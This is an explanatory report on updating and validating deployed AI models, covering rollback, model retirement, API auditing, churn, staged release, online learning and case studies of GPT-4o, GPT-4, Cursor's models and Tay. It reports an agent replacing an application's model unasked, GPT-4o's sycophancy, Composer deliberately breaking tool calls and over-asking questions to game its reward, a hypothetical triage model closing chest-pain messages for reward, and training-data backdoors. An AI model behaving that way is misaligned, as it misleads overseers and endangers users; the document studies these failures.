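### Rolling back an update

A rollback replaces a faulty new version with an earlier one. For the clinic, it could work as follows.

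1. Stop the new version from writing to memory and other databases, and copy their current contents. If its replies are dangerous, take it out of service and have nurses read the messages in the meantime.
2. Load the old weights, prompt, tools, index and filter as one set, and compare their hashes with the record.
3. Send the 2,000 test messages and compare the answers with the saved ones.
4. Direct a small share of patients' messages to the old version, and the rest if nothing goes wrong.
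5. Keep the new version's files and logs so that engineers can look for the fault.

A change in data format can block the second step. If the update split one database field, "drug and dose", into two, the old version will not find the field it needs. The clinic can prevent this by filling in both the old and the new fields until it is sure it won't need to go back.

Restoring the old version's weights leaves the new version's notes in memory. If the new version wrongly noted that a patient has no allergies, the old version will read that note and repeat the mistake. Restoring the memory from before the update removes the false note, but also everything patients have reported since, which may include a real allergy. If every note is labelled with the version that wrote it, staff can set aside the new version's notes and review them.

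Changes to the program that calls the model can also prevent a rollback from restoring the old behaviour. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets a temperature other than the default. A customer who uses another temperature therefore has to remove that setting to upgrade. If the customer later rolls back to an older model without restoring the setting, the model will run at the default temperature instead of the one the customer had tested. Practising the rollback before each release can reveal such problems while the old version is still running.

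Restoring a version also requires that its saved files have not been altered. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports that a coding agent replaced the model behind an application without being asked, which is a good reason to restrict which people and programs can write to the model store. Programs that train models should be able to add files but not overwrite or release them, and a person should approve each release. The records need separate protection, because anyone who can change both the weights and the recorded hash can make them match. The serving program can then check the hash each time it loads a model and stop if the file is not on the approved list.

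### Names and retirement dates of rented models

Many organizations use a model through a provider's API and don't hold its weights, so they can enter only a name in the "weights" row. Some names always refer to the same version, but providers redirect others to a newer version when they release it.

| Provider | Name for one version | Name that moves | Minimum notice of retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
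| Anthropic | `claude-sonnet-4-6` | `claude-sonnet-4-5` | 60 days |
| OpenAI | `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | `chat-latest` | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialized variants |
| Google | `gemini-3.5-flash` | `gemini-flash-latest` | 2 weeks for preview models |

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a model name without a date refers to a single fixed version from the 4.6 generation onward. For earlier models, a name without a date points to the most recent dated version, so a customer who wants a fixed version has to use a dated name, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`.

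The version behind a moving name can change often. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new versions of `chat-latest` on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the version behind a "latest" name, and says its stable models "usually don't change". According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's changelog, `gemini-flash-latest` moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026. A customer who tests one version and then calls the model by a moving name can end up relying on a version they have never tested.

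A fixed model name is safer, but it covers less than the full version record. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a name, but warns that updates to its request routing, safety classifiers and sampling can cause minor differences in behaviour. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI corrected a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, three days after releasing them. The names stayed the same, but test results from the first three days no longer described the service, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

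Fixed names also expire. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 14 months after the date in the model's name. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, and Google's *model versions* describes retired Google models as permanently deactivated. With 60 days' notice, a hospital that needs 90 days to validate a replacement has to start testing before the retirement is announced.

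Customers cannot roll back to a retired model unless they have another source for it. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so a model may stay available there after Anthropic retires it. OpenAI sometimes sells continued access to a retired model. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its old models and hopes to make the models available again, but customers cannot load those weights themselves. Some customers may also be unable to use a model that is still in service. In September 2026, Google limited Gemini 2.5 to people who had actively used it, so a company that had not could no longer choose it as a fallback.

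Customers can sometimes restore a fine-tuned model that they can no longer rebuild. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers cannot start new training jobs, but they can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. After that, they can neither restore nor rebuild them. OpenAI will also end its stored prompts and its evaluation service on 30 November 2026. Customers who keep their prompts and test results only there would lose those parts of the record too, so they should keep their own copies.

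### What a customer can check

A customer who never receives the weights cannot compute their hash and can only judge the model by its answers. *AgentProv* (2026) lists what a provider might serve in place of the advertised model, including a compressed copy or a cheaper imitation. Its test repeatedly has the model choose between tools, then compares how often it picks each one with the frequencies from a trusted copy. The test distinguished the two models in all 630 pairs evaluated.

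*API-TAIL* (2026) covers the harder case where the provider uses the substitute for only some requests. It measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model. Legitimate changes to settings such as temperature shift this measurement for all answers together, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that remain unusual at any temperature. When 10% of answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings.

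The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. That may be low enough for a single investigation, but a customer who tested every month could have up to a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests were independent. An alarm is therefore a reason to test again before accusing the provider.

Both methods need something to compare with. A customer can run a trusted copy of an open-weight model, but not of Claude or GPT-6. Some providers also return less information than before. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not return token probabilities. Customers of closed models can compare new answers with saved ones. This may reveal a change, but not whether the weights, the filter or the routing caused it.

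*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also recognize test questions that follow an unusual pattern and send only those to the genuine model. Test questions should therefore look like the customer's ordinary requests.

### Proving how a model was trained

Even a customer who has the model's weights cannot use them to tell whether the developer described the training truthfully. Hatta's 2026 proposal for reproducible builds would let outsiders check this. Developers would publish a machine-readable list of every input, including the exact training data, and make the training deterministic where they can. They would also specify the hardware or supply software that keeps the hardware from affecting the result. Independent organizations would repeat the training, or at least run the finished model, and publish hashes of the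 results.

Hatta wrote the proposal with self-modifying future systems in mind. Such a system would need a signed log of every change, and its modified training program would have to remain reproducible, which Hatta describes as an open research problem. The last of the seven requirements is affordability, so Hatta would start with small, specialized models.

Developers also often cannot share the data because of privacy or copyright. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI therefore requires only enough information for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This is a sensible compromise for people who want to modify a model, but it does not allow an exact check of a rebuilt model against the original, because equivalent data will not produce identical weights.

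Repeating only parts of a run, as Hatta suggests for large models, takes less computation, but a dishonest trainer could pass off cheating as rounding differences between chips. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much gradients differ between honest runs on different GPUs and used the results to set a limit. A company that trains a model for someone else has to commit to its saved checkpoints before it learns which parts the auditors will repeat. If the gradients differ by more than the limit, the auditors reject the work.

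In their experiments, the method caught every case of skipped data, reduced precision and data tampering. An attacker who knew the limit and stayed within it could not change the model's behaviour as intended, although the same kind of attack defeated an earlier method, Proof-of-Learning. Saving a checkpoint only every 2,000 steps cut storage by a factor of almost 2,000, and the checks added 14.3% to the computation. When Su and colleagues reused the limit for other datasets and chips, it wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest work.

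The method assumes that most of the auditors are honest and that the training company wants to make money. The company pays a deposit, which it loses if the auditors catch it. If they would catch a certain deviation 10% of the time, the deposit has to exceed nine times the gain from getting away with it:

0.9 × gain < 0.1 × deposit

This can deter a company that wants to save computing time, but deterring someone who wants to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret input) may require an impossibly large deposit.

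*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way for the developer's machines to record training as it happens. At each step, a program stores fingerprints of the weights and the data in a signed chain, and it repeats randomly chosen steps to check them. This made training a model with two billion parameters take up to 19% longer. If the developer discloses the data and the weights, others can use the chain to check whether a given text was part of the recorded training. The proof depends on the assumption that the developer cannot extract or imitate the signing program, which runs on a machine the developer controls.

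Zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a calculation was correct, need less trust and don't reveal the calculation's inputs. Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. But if the time grew in proportion to model size, each update of a 10-billion-parameter model would take about 17 minutes, and 100,000 updates would take about three years.

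Chips could also record snapshots of the weights, which would make it harder to invent a training history afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that such logging was one to five years away. It also suggested that a data centre trusted by both sides could repeat parts of a run, so that a developer would not have to publish its data or methods. All these checks concern only whether the training happened as described, so if the clinic's nurses had labelled urgent messages as routine, a verified run would still produce a dangerous model.

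## Comparing a retrained model with the one it replaces

Before a developer replaces one model with another, somebody has to find out which answers will change and whether the changes are improvements. Average scores hide most of this, so engineers also count the inputs on which the two models differ. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, called the share of such inputs churn:

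churn = inputs on which the two models give different outputs ÷ all inputs

Churn includes corrections as well as new mistakes. The harmful changes are negative flips, inputs that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured them as a rate:

negative flip rate = inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all inputs

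Suppose two models each classify 90% of 10,000 inputs correctly and disagree on 10.7% of them, as Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers did on average. If there are only two possible answers, the counts must be as follows.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,465 | 535 |
| Old model wrong | 535 | 465 |

Switching models changes 1,070 outputs. Half of the changes are new errors and half are corrections, so accuracy stays at exactly 90%. With more than two possible answers, the new model can also replace one wrong answer with another, so at most 535 of the changes are new errors.

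A common statistical test for comparing two classifiers on the same inputs is McNemar's test. It uses b, the number of inputs that only the old model got right, and c, the number that only the new model got right:

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (535 − 535)² ÷ 1,070 = 0

If the models were equally accurate, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. Zero is correct here because the test detects changes in accuracy, not churn. Five corrections and five new errors would also give zero. A significant result does not rule out harm either. If a new model makes 600 corrections and 470 new errors, the value is 15.8, which is strong evidence that it is more accurate, but it still fails on 470 inputs that the old model got right.

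Churn also makes improvements harder to confirm. Cormier and colleagues compare a model that is 90% accurate with a replacement that is 91% accurate. If the replacement only corrects errors, churn is 1%, and ten labelled differences are enough to show that it is better. If the two models make entirely different mistakes, churn is 19%, and the replacement is right in only 10 of every 19 differences. Confirming the same improvement then takes almost 1,000 labelled differences.

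Large gains in accuracy do not eliminate negative flips. Yan and colleagues found that replacing AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 still produced new errors on 3% of the test images. They also found that negative flips tend to occur where the models are uncertain, but the levels of uncertainty on these inputs and on others overlapped heavily. A developer who reviews only the uncertain answers will therefore miss some negative flips.

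### When a more accurate model makes a team worse

New errors do more harm when people have already learned which of a system's predictions to trust. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps accepting predictions that she should now check.

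Bansal and colleagues tested the effect by having online workers play a 150-round game. In each round, an AI assistant judged whether an object was defective. Accepting a correct judgement earned the worker 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The worker could also have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its judgement would earn nothing on average. But its errors followed a rule, for example that it was wrong about every blue square, and workers could make money by learning it.

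After 75 rounds, the assistant's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers earned more if the new version failed only on objects that the old one had also got wrong. If it made errors that the old one had not made, workers earned less than they would have with the old version, because they had to learn a new rule.

The loss can be large. A worker who knows the old rule perfectly accepts 80 of every 100 judgements and earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. If the new version makes 15 errors, all on objects on which the worker still trusts it, a worker who keeps following the old rule earns only 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents.

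The workers learned the result of every decision immediately, and their scores settled again after the disruption. A doctor may wait weeks to find out that a prediction was wrong, so relearning would probably take longer in a hospital.

Bansal and colleagues also measured a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model still gets right. In the example above, it is 8,465 ÷ 9,000 = 94%. They trained two types of classifier to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved the AUC in all six cases, but the compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Few real updates increase the training data 25-fold, so ordinary retraining probably preserves more of the old model's correct answers.

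### Training the new model to stay close to the old one

Developers can reduce churn by starting training from the old weights instead of random ones. Yan and colleagues tried this with an image classifier after doubling its training data. Compared with starting from random weights, it reduced negative flips from 3.98% to 3.28% but raised the new model's error rate from 23.7% to 24.9%.

Another method, distillation, trains the new model to match the old model's outputs as well as the correct labels. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn. The weakness of distillation is that the new model also learns the old model's mistakes.

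Cormier and colleagues avoided this by using the old model's outputs only where they were right. With labels of −1 and +1, the new model's training targets were

½ × old output + ½ × label, if the old model was right

½ × label, if the old model was wrong

If the label is +1 and the old model's output was 0.6, the new model's training target is 0.8. Training on such targets reduced churn in all nine combinations of three datasets and three learning methods, generally by about 20% and at most by 46%. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 percentage points. In one case, the chance of confirming the improvement by labelling 100 examples on which the models disagreed rose from 42% to 87%. In another, it fell from 42% to 16% because the new model lost part of its already small gain in accuracy.

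Yan and colleagues' version, focal distillation, uses the old model's outputs for every training example but gives six times as much weight to the examples the old model got right. They tested it on ImageNet by training the same 18-layer network twice.

| Method | Error rate of the new model | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra penalty for negative flips | 29.34% | 5.72% |
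| Distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |

The penalty gives extra weight to the new model's errors on examples that the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues proposed the same formula and found that it could make logistic regression noticeably more compatible with little loss of performance. It worked much less well for Yan and colleagues' networks, and on nature photographs it raised negative flips from 7.8% to 11.1%. It is therefore worth testing the penalty on the type of model being retrained before relying on it.

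Ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, gave the fewest negative flips. But both the old and the new version have to be ensembles, and each answer takes about 16 times as much computation. *Codistillation* trains two copies of a network at once, each partly to match the other's outputs. Only one copy is needed to serve users after training, so each answer takes less computation than with an ensemble. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) reports that codistillation reduced churn between retrained models by 35%.

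A developer can also keep the old model and choose between the two models' answers according to each model's confidence. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) reports less churn with this method than with distillation or ensembles, but the method requires keeping both models available.

Keeping a new model close to a much weaker one can prevent some negative flips but add a larger number of errors overall. When Yan and colleagues upgraded to a larger network with more training data, focal distillation reduced negative flips from 3.56% to 2.44% but raised the error rate from 23.8% to 27.9%. Per 10,000 images, that is about 112 fewer negative flips and 409 more errors overall. All these measurements come from models that choose from a fixed list of answers or estimate a probability, so they are weak evidence about how well the methods would work for a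 language model that writes text.

### Testing and releasing an update

Suppose a clinic that sorts patients' messages with Triage 14 has trained a replacement, Triage 15. The clinic can compare the two versions in the following order, with the steps that affect patients last.

1. Run both versions on a fixed regression set, here the 2,000 saved messages, and read every negative flip. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest also counting how often the type of response changes, for instance from answering a message to passing it to a person. That count misses a reply that changes from right to wrong, so nurses have to check the content too. The set also becomes less useful with repeated use. If engineers try 20 candidates on the same messages, the best score will be partly luck.

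2. Run both versions on fresh data, such as 20,000 recent messages. Cormier and colleagues recommend labelling only the inputs on which the versions disagree. If they disagree on 3%, nurses have to read 600 messages instead of 20,000. This cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make.

3. Compare the results by subgroup. If 100 of the 2,000 saved messages come from patients over 80, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% for these patients lowers the overall score by only half a percentage point. Abbas and colleagues argue that limits on serious failures should hold for each affected group. But results for small groups are noisy, and the clinic cannot check a group that its records don't identify.

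4. Test safety cases that must not fail, such as messages about new chest pain, and stop the release if even one does. The cases should include reworded messages, because an update can preserve the right answer to an input but lose it when someone alters the input slightly, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains. Harmless-looking training data are no reason to skip this step, since fine-tuning on such data can make a model fulfil more harmful requests. A clean result does not rule out rare failures, and the cases cover only dangers that somebody has thought of.

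5. Repeat each question several times if the system chooses words at random. Otherwise, ordinary randomness can look like an effect of the update. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between two versions, while repeated runs of a single version differed on only 2.8% or 7.0%. Even several attempts can miss a rare answer.

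6. Train the old recipe again and measure the churn between its two runs. If they disagree on 6% of messages and Triage 14 and 15 disagree on 7%, most of the churn would probably have occurred without any change to the recipe. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, estimate likely churn before an update in a similar way, by comparing models that fit the data almost equally well. A normal amount of churn can still include dangerous errors, so this comparison does not replace the safety cases.

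7. Try the new version on shadow traffic. It receives copies of live messages, but only the old version's replies reach patients, and the new version cannot book appointments or write to memory. This can reveal crashes, delays and unusual inputs. It cannot show how patients would react to the new replies, or how a conversation would continue after a different first reply.

8. Release the new version in stages, for example to 1% of messages, then 10%, then all of them, and agree in advance which results will trigger a rollback. If the clinic receives 10,000 messages a day, the first stage covers only 100 of them. A fault that affects one message in 1,000 would then take about 30 days to appear with 95% probability. Harm that develops slowly, or that patients don't notice, can pass through every stage.

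### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

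The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and data freshness. One added a reinforcement-learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this combined effect.

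Tests on saved prompts generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly wrong, and some were concerned about its tone, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to choose between the good test results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update.

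The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that learned to flatter people could therefore receive more reward in training and do better in the test. A slower release judged by the same ratings might not have exposed the problem either, though it would have affected fewer people.

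OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had shown that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to block launches over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the metrics look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce even small updates. This is the company's own account, so outsiders cannot check how it weighed the testers' warnings.

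### How GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023

Chen and colleagues, who worked outside the company, studied an earlier update by giving the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. The June version did much better on some and much worse on others.

| Task | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones (1,000 questions) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
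| Counting "happy" numbers in an interval (500 questions) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removal of any surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Answering questions that need several facts (7,405 questions) | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Directly answering sensitive questions (100 questions) | 21% | 5% |

The first version of the study used only prime numbers, and Confino (2023), writing in *Fortune*, reported a fall in accuracy from 98% to 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, then tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". Because the first test contained only primes, a change in how the model guessed had looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

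Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, but the March version still scored 84%. The choice of numbers probably explains why this differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's result. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every composite number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000. In that range, about two-thirds of composite numbers are divisible by 2 or 5, which is clear from their last digit. The March version identified 70% of the composites in this test, so it may have identified the easy ones and defaulted to "prime" for most of the others.

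Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the study tested only whether the code ran as delivered, not whether it was correct. The June version tended to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version did better than the March one. A customer whose software ran the answers directly would still have seen the June code fail.

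The main criticism was that the study confused behaviour with capability. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a model gets its abilities mostly from pretraining, while fine-tuning strongly affects which of them it shows in response to a given prompt. They saw evidence of changed behaviour but none of lost ability.

They were right about the primes and the code, but the later test with happy numbers is harder to explain as a change in guessing. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Answering "one" for every interval would have been right about a third of the time. The March version scored 83.6%, so it could usually count the happy numbers in an interval. The June version scored 35.2%, hardly better than that guess. The prompt asked both versions to work step by step, but the June version mostly gave only a final answer. Its responses averaged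 10 characters, compared with 2,164 in March. It may still have been able to count happy numbers but needed a different prompt to do so.

A customer may be able to restore a model's earlier behaviour by rewording the prompt, but recovering a lost ability requires a different model or further training. Either way, the customer has a new combination of model and prompt to test.

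## Letting a system learn after deployment

The clinic could test Triage 15 thoroughly because Triage 14 kept answering patients in the meantime. Online learning can remove that time for testing, because the model changes while it is in use. After the first update, the version that passed the tests is no longer in service. Its test results may still be roughly right for the new weights, but checking would require testing those weights, and by then the system may have changed again.

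Few widely used language models learn this way. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update them centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did well has no effect on its weights, and that a chatbot which seems to remember its user is reading notes from a separate database. If every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily make a model racist, and enough updates from even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

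### How learning in use changes a model

Suppose that the clinic lets its triage model learn from patients' messages as nurses deal with them. A tiny version of the model scores urgency with two weights:

score = a × (1 if the message mentions pain) + b × (1 if it mentions the chest)

With a = b = 0.5, a message about chest pain scores 1, which means urgent. Then many patients write about painful knees, and nurses label these messages 0. Each one lowers a but doesn't change b, because the messages don't mention the chest. Once a reaches 0, chest pain scores only 0.5. The weights a = 0 and b = 1 would handle both kinds of message correctly, but the new messages never raise b.

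Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A network that trains only on new data loses skills it had before. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the clinic's model, repeating the old chest-pain messages would raise b to 1. A larger model may not help, since *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow.

Much of the forgetting in language models seems to come from words that the new data leave out. Each token has its own row of weights, called its output embedding, which helps determine the token's score. Training slightly lowers a token's score whenever another token is the right answer, so the score of a token that never appears in the new data only goes down. The gradients are tiny, but Adam, a widely used training method, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a steady gradient of one millionth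 moves a weight about as far as a steady gradient of one. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traced forgetting mainly to these rows. A small change to the training method removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable. Editing the affected rows afterwards recovered less than 5%, so a developer has to prevent this kind of forgetting during training.

Other losses are easier to undo. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) distinguishes true forgetting from "spurious" forgetting, which brief fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples can often reverse. A patient who writes to the system before the repair is still affected by the loss.

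Feedback loops arise when a model's outputs influence the data it learns from later. Suppose the nurses check only the messages that the model marks as urgent, and it marks 90 of every 100 urgent messages. The other ten enter the clinic's records as routine, and the next update trains the model to treat such messages as routine. If each update loses a tenth of the urgent messages the model still catches, it will catch fewer than half of all urgent messages after six updates. The clinic's own statistics won't show this decline, because the missed messages are counted as correct answers.

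People often propose online learning as a remedy for drift, a change over time in the data or in what the right answers are. But a system that adapts to new patients can also lose what it knew about the others. A simple way to keep an estimate up to date is

new estimate = old estimate + 0.01 × (latest value − old estimate)

After 300 messages, the earlier estimate has a weight of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If parents of feverish children send 300 messages in one week, the model's estimate will be based almost entirely on those messages, and what it learned earlier will have little influence on its answer to an elderly patient who writes the following Monday.

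People may also corrupt the data deliberately, which is known as poisoning. A small share of users can have a large effect. If ordinary users rate one answer in 100 and attackers rate every answer, attackers who make up 1% of users supply about half of the ratings. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns that poisoned data can plant a backdoor that may be hard to detect. A regression test that doesn't include the backdoor's secret trigger won't reveal it.

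Reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward, can happen even when users are honest. If the clinic rewards the model for every message it closes without a nurse's help, the model can increase its reward by closing messages about chest pain instead of passing them to a nurse. The reward rises as the service gets worse, so the developer needs another measure to detect the problem.

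### Why a low average error is not enough

Mathematicians have proved guarantees for online learning, but the standard ones limit the total error over a long period. One well-known algorithm chooses among N models at random for each case, favouring those that have made the fewest errors so far. Over T cases, its expected number of errors exceeds that of the best single model by at most

√(T × ln N ÷ 2)

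With ten models and 10,000 cases, the excess is at most 107 errors. As the number of cases grows, the excess per case shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm does almost as well on average as if the developer had known the best model from the start.

The formula does not limit when the errors happen. Many of the 107 can fall on one afternoon, most likely just after the data have changed, while the algorithm still favours a model that used to work. The guarantee is also relative to the best of the ten models, so if that model makes 1,000 errors, the algorithm may make 1,107.

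Validation has to provide evidence about the version that will handle the next patient. If a system sees the same number of patients each day, makes no errors for 99 days and is wrong about every patient on the 100th, its average error rate is 1%, but nobody would approve the version running on the 100th day.

### Cursor's coding models

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two commercial models that learn from their users. The smaller one, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains Tab on whether users accept or reject its suggestions.

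In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The training formula works only with suggestions generated by the current weights. Each update makes the existing data out of date, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users to collect data for the next update. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

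The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer suggestions that they would have rejected.

A feedback loop is possible here too, because when Tab shows nothing, Cursor does not find out whether the user would have accepted a suggestion. If the model underestimates how likely users are to accept its suggestions in a rare programming language, it will stop showing them and collect no evidence of its error. Random variation in the model's choices protects against this only while the model still makes such suggestions occasionally.

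Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a larger model that edits files and runs commands. In a March 2026 post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a benchmark of real-world software engineering. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the checkpoint.

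This is safer than changing the weights after every request, because each version is tested before release and stays fixed until the next one. In A/B tests, the loop improved Composer 1.5 modestly. Its edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without uncertainty ranges. The first two measure the kind of reaction that the loop rewards, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent check would be. Thumbs-up ratings were similarly a poor check on GPT-4o.

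Composer also learned two ways of avoiding bad rewards. The first was to make a broken tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, a task with a 30% chance of success has an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a discarded example counts as 0. Training never rewarded the broken calls directly. But each failure made a real attempt less likely the next time, and since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, the unpenalized ones became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company discovered it.

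The other evasion was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward never penalised asking too many questions, and without a correction the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. By contrast, Tab's drop in suggestions had been a success, because its designers had chosen the 25% threshold deliberately. Caution and evasion can look the same on a graph of how often a model acts, so somebody has to read examples to tell them apart.

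Jackson and colleagues argue that real use makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also more likely to be caught. A model that exploits its reward in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, and each complaint helps the company fix the reward. Simulated training can also make reward hacking worse. Cursor said that training Composer 2.5 on more synthetic tasks had made it more prone to reward hacking, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). But complaints reveal only the faults that users notice. A programmer will notice when Composer refuses to write code, but may not notice a security hole in code that works.

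The loop may also adapt the model to whoever uses it most. Jackson and colleagues see this as an opportunity for Cursor to tailor Composer to particular organizations or types of work. But users who write in a rare language contribute little to the reward, which is a reason to keep a separate test for each important group.

### Whether Tay was learning

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an older and better-known example, but people often misremember what it shows. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down within 16 hours. By then it had posted more than 95,000 tweets, some of them racist and abusive. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reports that users of the message board 4chan organized an attack, largely through a built-in function that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to. Tay also made offensive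 remarks that no one had told it to repeat.

Microsoft said of its chatbot Tay, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," in a statement quoted by Ingram (2016). But a program can repeat a phrase on demand without learning anything. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), the computer scientist Kristian Hammond described Tay as recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words, and thought it was hard to call that learning. PCWorld noted that Microsoft did not explain exactly how the attack worked.

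None of these accounts contains evidence that Tay's weights changed during those 16 hours. A growing store of users' phrases would explain the unprompted remarks just as well. Tay shows how quickly a coordinated group can corrupt a system that reuses its users' words, but it provides little evidence about the effects of updating weights. One simple fix Hammond mentions, keeping newly learned material out of public posts, would have helped in either case because it restores the delay between learning something and acting on it.

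### Testing at the speed of release

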